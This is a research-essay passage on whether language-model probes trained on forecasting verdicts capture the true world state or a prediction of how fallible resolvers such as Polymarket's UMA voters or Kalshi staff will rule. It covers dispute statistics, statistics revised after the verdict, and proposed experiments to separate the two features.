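To predict a careless resolver, a model must work out what someone would conclude from only part of the evidence. Psychologists test the same ability in people with false-belief stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports an experiment that used such stories with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. In the second version, she is in much the same position as platform staff who never open the annex to Halden Freight's filing.

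Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could identify what was actually in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for models that process video as well as text.

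The representations also affect what the model says. Without intervention, Mistral-7B correctly answered 33% of the questions about characters with false beliefs. Adding a direction for "the character thinks this is true, but it is false" to its activations raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy on characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, such interventions also worked on tasks other than the one used to train the probe.

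However, a model may not store the facts and someone's beliefs as two separate, complete features. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the activations from one prompt to another to see which parts controlled the answer.

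Steele and colleagues found a set of directions, called a slot, that holds the colour. A slot identified using only questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87–95% of its usual effect across three models. A different set of directions, the router, acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. When they copied the router's state from a question about belief into a neutral question about the cup, the model always answered with the believed colour. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

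If models treat resolvers in the same way, results would depend heavily on the prompt, because a model might choose between "what happened" and "what the staff will record" only at the end of the question. A researcher who looked only at earlier tokens could find one truth-like value and no obvious resolver feature, even though the model could predict the resolver when asked. But those tokens contain other information besides the slot. In one model, an ordinary linear probe distinguished colours that belonged to a belief from colours that belonged to reality with perfect accuracy. A probe can therefore find the distinction in places where the model doesn't seem to use it to choose an answer.

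Steele and colleagues also changed which events a character had seen, and the model's answer about that character's belief changed in about 99% of cases. A resolver feature would need this kind of reasoning. But these stories state what each person saw, and the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. A forecasting model would have to infer what a resolver will read weeks later, often with little information about the resolver.

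*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that changing the answer format, such as from Yes/No to A/B, can also change a model's stated answer while its judgement stays readable in its activations. The format interferes in the later layers, after the judgement is already readable. Like the results on quirky models, this is a reason to look for a truth feature in earlier layers.

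### Reproducing disputed verdicts

Only one of these studies deals with verdicts from a real forecasting platform. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) examined 259 disputed Polymarket questions that later reached a final verdict. Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token can vote on such disputes. The researchers gave the rules to five AI models with web search and asked them to work out the correct resolution using only information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

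In a separate test, four of the models predicted whether each question would be disputed, given only the rules and the dates. Half of the 1,098 questions had led to disputes, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Agreement with final verdicts | Accuracy at predicting disputes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 57.0% |
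| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | Not tested |

The high agreement doesn't show that models have learned how token holders vote, because a model with no information about the voters could agree with them just as often. Suppose a model uses only the facts and the rules, and answers 95% of the questions correctly. If the voters are also right on 95% and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the model and the voters will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the questions. A model that predicted the votes with 90% accuracy without using the facts would get almost the same score.

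The most informative questions would be those where the voters went against the evidence. Wen and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers, so they couldn't identify these questions. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with the final verdict on 27 questions. Some of these disagreements may be the model's errors and others the voters'. It would help to know whether the three best models disagreed with the verdict on the same questions, since that would suggest that the evidence supported a different answer. An auditor would still have to check the evidence to be sure.

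Other features of the test make the agreement harder to interpret. An instruction in the prompt was the only safeguard against using later information, so a web search could have returned a page that reported the verdict. It could also have returned the market price, which reflects what traders expected the resolver to do. The paper does not give the share of verdicts that were No, so it is unclear how well a model would have done by always choosing the more common answer. Some verdicts may not have come from a vote. A typical record in the data shows a proposed answer, a dispute, a second proposal and then a final resolution, and the second proposal would have become final automatically if nobody challenged it.

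The poor results at predicting disputes are weak evidence against a resolver feature. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mostly on later events and conflicting reports, which weren't available to the models in this test. A forecaster who has followed the news would have more information. The rules may also contain more information than the best score suggests. GPT-4o's 40% is too far below 50% to be chance on 1,098 questions, and reversing all its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the other models. Its answers appear to reflect a real difference between the two groups of questions, but in the wrong direction. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

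Disputed verdicts and wrong verdicts are different sets, so a model that predicts disputes poorly could still have learned that a certain platform's staff rarely open annexes.

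## Records of how verdicts depart from events

Whether a model could predict a resolver's mistakes depends on how the resolver works and what tends to go wrong. Polymarket's disputes leave a public record on a blockchain, which researchers have begun to analyse. No comparable record of wrong verdicts appears to exist, so most evidence about errors comes from individual cases and one small audit.

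### How platforms reach a verdict

Metaculus staff apply the resolution criteria and can annul a question they cannot settle. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, also relies on staff. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes an internal team that checks each outcome against a source named in advance, such as official statistics or league results. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases.

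Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a blockchain protocol that accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructs the procedure from contract code and blockchain records:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond as security.
2. Other people have a fixed period to dispute the answer by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer becomes the verdict.
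3. The first dispute resets the question, and a new round of proposals begins.
4. A dispute in the new round can send the question to a vote of UMA token holders.

According to Kota, the dispute period lasts between two hours and two days, a vote takes two to four days, and voters who are incorrect lose some of their tokens. UMA has no separate answer key, so "incorrect" presumably means different from the result of the vote. If so, a voter gains by predicting how the others will vote.

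This usually works because the truth is the most obvious answer for voters to agree on, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, explains. But voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large token holders visibly back a wrong answer early. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets, and that at least one voter had a financial stake in the result in about one dispute in five. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, reports these findings in a note about a market where it held a losing position.

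Traders know this, so a market price can correctly predict the ruling and still be biased about the event, as *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out. Market odds are an imperfect stand-in for a current-belief feature because they may already include a prediction of the resolver's ruling.

Polymarket can also publish clarifications while a market is open. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official ones across about 185,000 questions, and most came after the question opened but before anyone proposed an answer. According to Polymarket's documentation, a clarification should not change a question's basic intent. Galaxy reports that, in practice, UMA voters treat clarifications as binding and have never overturned one. A forecaster may therefore have relied on rules that the resolver later interpreted using a new clarification. To define the world state on such a question, a researcher has to choose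 which version of the rules to use, and the natural choice seems to be the one the model could read when it made its prediction.

### How often people dispute a verdict

The largest count comes from Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*. They collected 802,863 Polymarket markets created between January 2023 and May 2026, of which 529,408 have a log that would show a dispute. People disputed 1,634 of these, or 0.31%.

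Nechepurenko found a higher dispute rate of about 1% (1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a single question can go through several proposals and disputes, and the samples cover different periods.

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, the rate varies widely with the source that settles the market.

| Source | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
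| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports results | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The last rate is based on only 18 disputes. Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet will mention a certain word also had a high rate, at 1.64%.

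Mahrous and Di Pietro then tried to predict disputes using only what was available when a market opened, such as its topic, wording and named source. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.78. The 5% of markets it ranked as riskiest included 27% of all disputes, but disputes are so rare that people disputed only about 1.7% of the markets in that group.

Several features of a market's text went with a higher risk of dispute. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty raised the odds of a dispute by 23%. Markets without an identifiable source had about five times the odds of those that used a mechanical feed. Markets with a clause on edge cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those without one. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such a clause, those covering more contingencies had lower odds.

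The language models that Wen and colleagues asked to predict disputes did worse. Their best accuracy was 57% on a set in which half the markets were disputed. The statistical model's AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71% on such a set, under standard assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the statistical model learned from over a thousand disputes, while the language models saw nine disputed examples and three undisputed ones. Still, it suggests that a language model trained on a platform's history could predict its disputes better than these did.

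### Disputes and errors

A dispute shows only that somebody thought a proposed answer was worth challenging. The answer may have been right, or it may have been premature and become correct a week later. If it was wrong, the dispute may have led to the right verdict.

Many errors probably go undisputed. Galaxy reports that disputing a verdict in one large market required a bond of about $750, and nearly a third of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample attracted less than $1,000 of trading in total. Few people would put up such a bond to correct a verdict on which hardly anyone had bet. Disputes do seem to be concentrated in markets with more money at stake, since the disputed 0.31% of markets accounted for 8.6% of trading volume.

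Undisputed markets could contain more wrong verdicts than disputed ones even if their error rate were very low. If 10% of the 1,634 disputed markets and 0.1% of the others ended with a wrong verdict, there would be about 163 wrong verdicts in disputed markets and 528 in undisputed ones.

Measuring the error rate requires somebody to check verdicts against the evidence. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI resolver in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 brought in when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each.

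The expert found four errors. Two were wrong answers, a Yes that should have been No and a No that should have been Yes. The other two were questions that should have been annulled but had a recorded answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

They also put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Annulments do little harm to a set of labels, because a researcher can leave those questions out. A missed annulment is worse, because it adds a Yes or No label for a question that had no valid answer.

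Comparing verdicts with AI judgements takes less work and can identify verdicts worth checking. Kota had three language models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from retrieved evidence. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, their answer matched Kalshi's verdict 97.87% of the time, leaving about a dozen mismatches. Some of these may be Kalshi's errors, but the models' errors were fairly strongly correlated (0.53 to 0.69), so many of the mismatches are probably mistakes the models share.

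A platform may also publicly disagree with a verdict without changing it. Galaxy notes that Polymarket cannot reverse a UMA verdict and could only give refunds in a 2024 market about Barron Trump and the DJT cryptocurrency. Anyone who took labels from UMA's records would presumably still get the original verdict.

### Facts disclosed after the deadline

In May 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether MicroStrategy, a company now called Strategy that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any of it by the end of the month. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* preserves the rules as they stood before the dispute. The market would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, and No otherwise. The primary source was information from the company and on-chain data (public blockchain records), but a consensus of credible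 reporting could also count.

Strategy disclosed on 1 June, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. The figures were as of 4 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, so the sales took place at least eight hours before the deadline.

In Galaxy's account, the price of a Yes share, which pays $1 if the answer is Yes, then rose from about 10 cents to about 80. Polymarket posted a clarification that no sale had been confirmed within the market's time frame, and that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify". Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds. Two successive proposals to resolve the market No were disputed, and it resolved No after a final review. Markets in the same series with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without a dispute.

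The headline event clearly happened, but whether the company met the criteria depends on how one reads them. Coin Insider observes that the rules were unclear about whether proof had to be available before the deadline. The condition concerned the sale, and the text did not require anyone to announce it by 31 May, although one can argue that a market has to resolve on what is known when it closes.

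Polymarket also wrote explicit disclosure conditions into other markets. One Polymarket document uses the same source wording for a market on bitcoin sales and also lists a market on the company's total holdings that depends on an official announcement within the time frame. On the most natural reading of the original rules, the world state was therefore Yes and the verdict was No. If the clarification counts as part of the rules, the verdict was correct.

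This case is unusually useful because the filing states when the sales took place, whereas in other disputes over timing, the time of the event is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that in early March traders were still arguing over whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei had been "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. They had bet more than $115 million on the question, and the dispute depended on the timeline of an attack.

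### Wording that does not settle the answer

In 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the outfit lacked a tie or did not match. People proposed both Yes and No, both proposals were disputed, and the final verdict was No. Traders complained that the decision was subjective and that a few large holders had too much power. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied claims of manipulation.

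Photographs showed exactly what Zelensky wore, so nobody was missing any evidence. If the criteria don't determine whether those clothes were a suit, the question has no definite world state, as with the 99-year lease on Halden's terminal. The verdict could still favour a resolver feature. Suppose a model has no view on what counts as a suit, so its truth feature is at 50%, while its resolver feature correctly gives a 20% chance of a Yes verdict. The resolver feature's expected Brier score is then better by 0.09.

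Some market terms are vague only in borderline cases. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over one such term after the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. A strict reader would lean towards No because an interim agreement doesn't sound permanent, but someone thinking of a peace deal more loosely might say Yes. In mid-June 2026 the decision was up to UMA's token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power.

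A market's format can also rule out the right answer. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title at the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket's system allowed only one winner to resolve as true. A truth feature could reasonably have given each player a high probability of winning if the model had predicted the tie, but a resolver feature would have had to divide the probability between them.

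### Sources that fail or mislead

Criteria usually name a source so that the resolver doesn't have to investigate the event, but this creates a problem when the source doesn't publish the needed data. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' audit would have annulled three questions, and all three had this problem. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources never published the figures needed for the other two. The automated system annulled one of the three and resolved the others as Yes or No.

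These mistakes seem to follow from a general habit. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. On their own, the agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

A market can also resolve on a source's claim instead of the fact that readers care about. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market on activity in wallets that Arkham, a blockchain data company, attributes to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. In early December, the market was still open after two proposals to resolve it as Yes had drawn disputes. Because the market relies on Arkham's attribution, a wrongly attributed wallet could satisfy the criteria without Satoshi doing anything. A Yes verdict could then accurately reflect activity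 in the wallet and still mislead anyone who had read only the headline.

People with money at stake may also manipulate the quantity that a source reports. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite research by Dai, Jia and Yu that found settlement manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin markets but not in the fifteen-minute ones. These markets pay out on whether the price rises or falls over a short window, so a trader who moves the price at the right moment could change the result. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) notes that Nasdaq and Cboe have also proposed event contracts linked to asset prices, so the problem may reach conventional exchanges.

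Interference of this kind does not necessarily make the verdict differ from the world state. If a trader pushes the reference price up, the criteria for "up" are met and the verdict of "up" is correct. A good truth feature would include the chance of manipulation in its estimate. But if a forged report fooled the news agencies into reporting that Halden Freight had sold its terminal, the platform's staff might record Yes although no sale had taken place.

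### Which departures a model could foresee

To foresee a departure, a model usually has to predict both that a tricky situation will arise and how the resolver will handle it. Suppose that on 25 May a model had given a 30% chance that Strategy would sell bitcoin in the last days of the month and disclose the sale in June, no chance of any other sale, and an 80% chance that the resolver would reject late proof. Its truth feature would read 30% and its resolver feature 6%. If these estimates were accurate, the resolver feature's expected Brier score would be better by about 0.06, compared with 0.72 for the Halden question with the hidden annex. Foreseeing a departure weeks ahead may therefore give the resolver feature only a small advantage.

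| Cause of the departure | What the model would have to foresee |
|---|---|
| Proof arrives after the deadline | The timing of the event and its disclosure, and the resolver's attitude to late proof |
| Criteria leave a word open | The borderline case, and the reading that voters will settle on |
| Only one answer can be true | A shared or tied result, and which answer the resolver will pick |
| The source publishes nothing | The gap, and whether the resolver will annul the question |
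| A forged or mistaken report | The false report, and whether the resolver will check it |
| Voters have money at stake | Which side large token holders will take |

The verdict in the Strategy case was hard to foresee even for traders who had read the filing. A Yes price of around 80 cents suggests that they saw only about a 20% chance of a No verdict, although the price may also reflect fees and the wait for a payout. A model familiar with earlier UMA votes might have done better, because voters rely on precedents that, according to Galaxy, are in archives and chat threads most traders have never seen.

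Models trained after June 2026 can learn from this verdict. Such departures will become much easier to predict if Polymarket keeps applying the same unwritten rule to late disclosures. If question writers instead add a deadline for proof to appear, verdicts will match events again.

Ties and shared titles are easier to handle because the format is public from the start, but they are rare. If the chance of a shared title is 1%, the truth and resolver features for each player should differ by at most one percentage point, which would have almost no effect on which feature scores better.

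Some source failures are easier to predict than others. Few models could have predicted months in advance that a government shutdown would stop a particular data series, but a model that checked the source when the question opened might detect that the source had never published the required figures. A model usually couldn't predict a one-off forgery, though it might predict the staff's tendency to trust news agencies.

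The *Wall Street Journal* investigation linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts, so a model with access to blockchain data might infer in advance which answer the voters would profit from. Voters can change their positions between the forecast and the vote, so this information would be most useful shortly before a market closes.

A forecasting model can probably learn a resolver's consistent habits most easily, such as the Gemini agents' tendency to avoid annulling questions, because they recur across many questions. But if the model resembles the AI that resolves the questions, it may misread the criteria in the same way, and its truth feature would then also match the mistaken verdict.

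## Question types that could separate the two features

Wrong verdicts are rare, and platforms' records seldom identify them. A researcher who wants to know which feature a set of verdicts has selected may do better to look for separating questions, on which the truth feature and the resolver feature have different values. The table shows roughly what those values should be in a well-informed model for seven types of question.

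| Question type | Example | Truth | Resolver | Current belief | Separates truth from resolver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain public event | Will Halden Freight's chairman resign by 30 June? | 90% | 90% | 40% | No |
| Fact that a decision creates | Will the court approve the terminal's sale? | 80% | 80% | 50% | No |
| Vague wording | Will Halden make a "major" sale? | No definite target | 20% | 50% | No |
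| Machine-checked mathematics | Is a certain conjecture true? | 10% | 10% | 80% | No |
| Fact hidden from the resolver | Did the directors know who controlled the buyer? | 85% | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| Statistic revised later | Did US employment fall in August 2025? (asked just after the first report) | 37% | 0% | 10% | Yes |
| One event on two platforms with the same criteria | Will Halden sell to an independent buyer? | 5% on both | 5% and 90% | 35% on both | Yes |

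### Where the features agree

Anyone can check whether a chairman has resigned, so a good forecast of the event is also a good forecast of the resolver's verdict. Questions about public events like this can rule out a current-belief feature when the model knows more than the public, but they can't separate a truth feature from a resolver-predicting feature.

Some questions are about facts that someone's decision creates, such as who wins an award or how a court rules. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. In an ordinary game the scorer's ruling is final, but there is a separate scoring rule, so the ruling can be wrong. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that this turns their work into scorer's discretion.

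On most forecasting questions, the platform's staff can misapply the criteria, as a referee can misapply the rules of a game. But a court can't be wrong about whether it approved a sale, even if it misread the law. When the question is whether a court will approve a sale, the truth feature itself has to predict a judge's decision, and the staff only copy the ruling.

Asking about the underlying fact can separate the two features again. Lenta and Beck compare cricket umpires with legal decision-makers in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*. In cricket, "Will the umpire give the batter out?" is about a decision, while "Did the ball touch the bat?" is about an event, and a recording may later show that the umpire got it wrong.

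Hart argued that judges have discretion at the margins of rules, where existing law doesn't settle a case. Vague forecasting questions, such as the one about Zelensky's suit, similarly leave the resolver to make part of the rule while applying it. A researcher should drop such questions before selecting a feature, because their verdicts can only select for features that predict the resolver.

Mathematical questions can't expose a resolver feature if they are settled by a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The checker's verdict matches the truth unless the program has a bug or somebody mistranslated the conjecture into formal language. These questions can still expose a current-belief feature, because mathematicians may have been wrong to believe the conjecture.

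### Facts hidden until after the verdict

The most direct way to separate the two features is to ask about a fact that the resolver can't see in time but that somebody later discloses. Strategy's June filing about its May bitcoin sales was such a disclosure, although that dispute also depended on how to read the rules.

Corrected company accounts are another source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) mentions that in 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998–2001. A platform that asked in 1999 how much Enron would earn that year would presumably have resolved the question with the original figure. Many data repositories no longer show the original values, so a researcher needs a copy of both versions.

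A present-day model's training data includes coverage of Enron, so the model may represent both what the company first reported and the fact that those figures were wrong. Its truth and resolver features should then point strongly to opposite answers. But the public also knows the figures were wrong, so a question about them can't separate truth from current belief. Separating those requires facts that are still secret when the model makes its prediction.

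Verdicts with later evidence are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to investigate a verdict that looks wrong. Suppose 10 of a platform's 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and evidence later surfaces on half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. About 9% of the verdicts with later evidence will then be wrong, compared with 1% of all verdicts. A feature that only responds to suspicious circumstances could do well on this sample.

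The way a researcher picks questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who knows that the question has already resolved can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way.

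A researcher can reduce both problems by fixing the list of questions in advance and choosing facts that will become public whatever the answer is. Suitable sources include archives that open on a set date and audits that cover every company in a group.

### Statistics revised after the verdict

Official statistics have scheduled corrections. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a first estimate of each month's change in payroll employment, then revises it twice over the next two months. About 55% of surveyed businesses reply in time for the first estimate and about 91% for the second, according to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026). BLS (2025) attributes the monthly revisions to late replies and recalculated seasonal adjustments.

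Prediction markets usually have to settle before the revisions are published. Kalshi's *PAYROLLS* rules and its general rules for economic statistics, *ECONSTAT*, both ignore revisions made after a contract expires. A Polymarket question preserved by Struct, a site that displays trading data, asked whether the jobs report due on 5 September 2025 would show a negative change for August. The first estimate was +22,000, so the criteria pointed to No. The second estimate was −4,000 and the third was −26,000.

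A No verdict here would be correct, because the criteria named the first report. After the revision, the verdict no longer matches the headline event, but it still matches the world state. If the model reads the market's full rules, its truth and resolver features should agree. To separate them, a researcher has to give the model a plain statement, such as "US payroll employment fell in August 2025", and label it using the revised figure. A resolver feature may give no clear reading on a sentence that mentions no platform, so the researcher would first have to check that it works on such sentences.

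Suppose it does, and the model has just read the first report. The resolver feature should read close to 0%. A truth feature should read higher, because the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 since 2003. If revisions are roughly normally distributed and equally likely to go up or down, a first estimate of +22,000 has about a 37% chance of ending below zero. Over many such questions, a reading of 37% would average a Brier score of 0.23 against the revised figures, compared with 0.37 for a reading of 0%.

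This test only requires the model to represent the first figure as uncertain, not to predict the direction of the revision. Accuracy wouldn't show the difference, because both readings are below 50%.

The two features differ more if the model can predict the direction of the revision. By 5 September 2025, BLS had published third estimates for January to June, and all six were lower than the first estimates, by an average of 81,000 jobs. A model that predicted a downward revision half that size for August would put the chance of a fall in employment at about 61%.

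Before the first report, the two features are much closer. If a model's forecast for the first estimate is 75,000, with a standard error of 75,000, it should give a 16% chance that the first estimate is negative and, if revisions are unpredictable, a 22% chance that the third is negative.

Economists have disagreed about how predictable revisions are. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied estimates of US gross national product from 1975 to 1982. They reasoned that if a first estimate is the final figure plus random measurement error, high first estimates will tend to be revised down. If the agency has already used its information efficiently, nothing known at the time will predict the revision. Revisions to annualized real growth between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final one were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. But apart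 from one minor revision, the revisions were not predictable from earlier estimates, interest rates or share prices. They caution that their sample was small.

Aruoba reached the opposite conclusion for major US statistics in *Data Revisions Are Not Well-Behaved*. The first announcements were biased, and information available at the time predicted the revisions. Professional forecasters ignored this predictability, so a current-belief feature might miss it too.

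The yearly benchmark revision, which aligns the payroll estimates with unemployment insurance records, also seems partly predictable. The Cleveland Fed found that past benchmark revisions help to predict later ones. The day before a preliminary benchmark announcement in September 2025, Harrison (2025) reported a central guess of about 750,000 fewer jobs over the year to March 2025, but warned against extending the pattern to later months. Always expecting downward revisions would be risky. All ten months of 2025 with both a first and a third estimate were revised down, but in November 2026 BLS (2026) raised its August figure from 133,000 to 186,000 and its September figure from 29,000 to 60,000.

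Revisions seldom turn a gain into a loss. Between January 2012 and November 2025, the first and third estimates had opposite signs in only three of the 166 months that have both. Thresholds other than zero would give more useful questions. In 2025, a threshold of 125,000 would have fallen between the two estimates in five months out of ten. Researchers should set the thresholds before the revised figures come out so that they don't pick only questions that suit one feature.

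### One event on two platforms

If two platforms apply the same criteria to the same event but use different resolvers, the truth feature should give the same reading for both, while the resolver feature's reading should differ if one resolver is more careful. A researcher can look for this difference without knowing which verdict is right.

Platforms with matching criteria are hard to find. Both Kalshi and Polymarket have had markets on the highest temperature in New York City, but *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) points out that Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so both platforms can be right while giving different answers. A truth feature should also give different readings for the two markets. The paper notes that similar markets can also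 differ in their cutoff times and rules for exceptions.

A better-known pair concerns the rapper Cardi B's appearance in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced and mouthed lyrics but did not audibly sing, hold a microphone or play an instrument. Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket's contract initially resolved to Yes, meaning she had performed, and that somebody disputed this. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) confirms that Polymarket counted the appearance as a performance. Kalshi called the case ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

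These verdicts don't form a clean pair either. In a notice quoted by the newsletter Next Event Horizon, Kalshi said that, under its full rules, celebrities who danced in the background without visibly singing or playing an instrument had not performed. Even if Polymarket had used identical rules, the pair would not be clean, because the wording left room for argument and Kalshi recorded neither Yes nor No.

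Nechepurenko (2026) applies the same caution to timing in *Two Models of Event Finality*. Words such as "resolved" and "settled" refer to different stages on the two platforms, so Nechepurenko rules out numerical comparisons until someone shows that the events and endpoints are comparable.

A researcher could create a pair instead of searching for one. They would give two groups of resolvers the same question and criteria, but show one group the full company filings and the other only agency reports.

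### Changing the resolver but not the event

An easier version of the same idea changes only the prompt. The researcher keeps the described event fixed, changes who will resolve the question or what they can see, and checks which feature's activation changes. For the Halden question, the prompt could include clues that the buyer is either an independent firm or one the chairman owns, and could describe the staff as either careful or careless. The features should then behave as follows.

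| Likely buyer | What the staff read | Truth | Resolver | Current belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firm | Every filing | 95% | 95% | 35% |
| Independent firm | Agency reports only | 95% | 95% | 35% |
| Chairman's firm | Every filing | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Chairman's firm | Agency reports only | 5% | 90% | 35% |

When the chairman's firm is the buyer, only the resolver feature should respond to how the staff are described. The truth feature should respond to the buyer under either description. Checking both responses matters because a feature that doesn't respond to the description of the staff may not respond to the facts either.

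The size of the movement can show whether a candidate feature mixes the truth with the resolver's view. The movement can be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rise from 5% to 90% is a change of 5.1 in log-odds. If the candidate rises only from 5% to 12%, the change is about 0.95, or 19% as large. This suggests that the candidate mostly tracks the truth but partly tracks the resolver's view.

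The test needs no verdicts, so a researcher can run it on unresolved questions. It resembles the experiments in which Steele and colleagues changed what a character had seen, except that here the model must work out what a resolver will conclude.

Its main weakness is that the changed text may also carry evidence about the event. If a prompt stresses that the staff read every filing, the model may infer that a filing contains something important. A truth feature would then also move, in response to that evidence. Even small wording differences can matter a great deal. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of one set of yes-no questions correctly, because the questions contained shortcuts to the answers.

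The cases with an independent buyer provide a partial check, because the description of the staff should not change either feature there. If it does, the researcher can subtract that change from the change seen when the buyer is the chairman's firm. This works if the description shifts the model's estimate equally in both cases, which it may not. A hint about hidden documents could have more effect when the buyer already looks suspicious.

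The prompt could also state that a lottery assigned the staff to the question after it was written. If the model treats that statement as true, the choice of staff would carry no evidence about the sale. Alternatively, the prompt could state who controls the buyer, which would leave little for the description to add. But a feature that is accurate on stated facts might still fail on facts the model has to infer.

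### A proposed experiment with a planted resolver

The intervention test examines features one at a time. A planted-resolver experiment could show whether verdicts actually lead researchers to choose the wrong one. The following design is a proposal:

1. Generate questions from stories about invented companies. A program decides whether each company meets the criteria, so the researcher knows the truth. The stories give clues but sometimes leave the outcome uncertain.
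2. Write a rule for the resolver, such as recording Yes whenever a news agency reports a sale, without opening any annex. Prepare sets of verdicts in which predictable departures make up 0%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% of the questions.
3. Train an open model on varied documents that mention the resolver's habits in passing. This is closer to how a model would learn about a real platform than the single name that marked the flawed answers in the quirky models.
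4. Search for truth-like directions without using the verdicts, then use 20, 100 or 1,000 verdicts to choose one.
5. Test the chosen direction on held-out separating questions that played no part in training or selection.

The departure rate affects only the verdicts used in step 4, so the same trained model works for all four rates. The next table gives the chance that a random set of verdicts contains at least one departure.

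| Departure rate | 20 verdicts | 100 verdicts | 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
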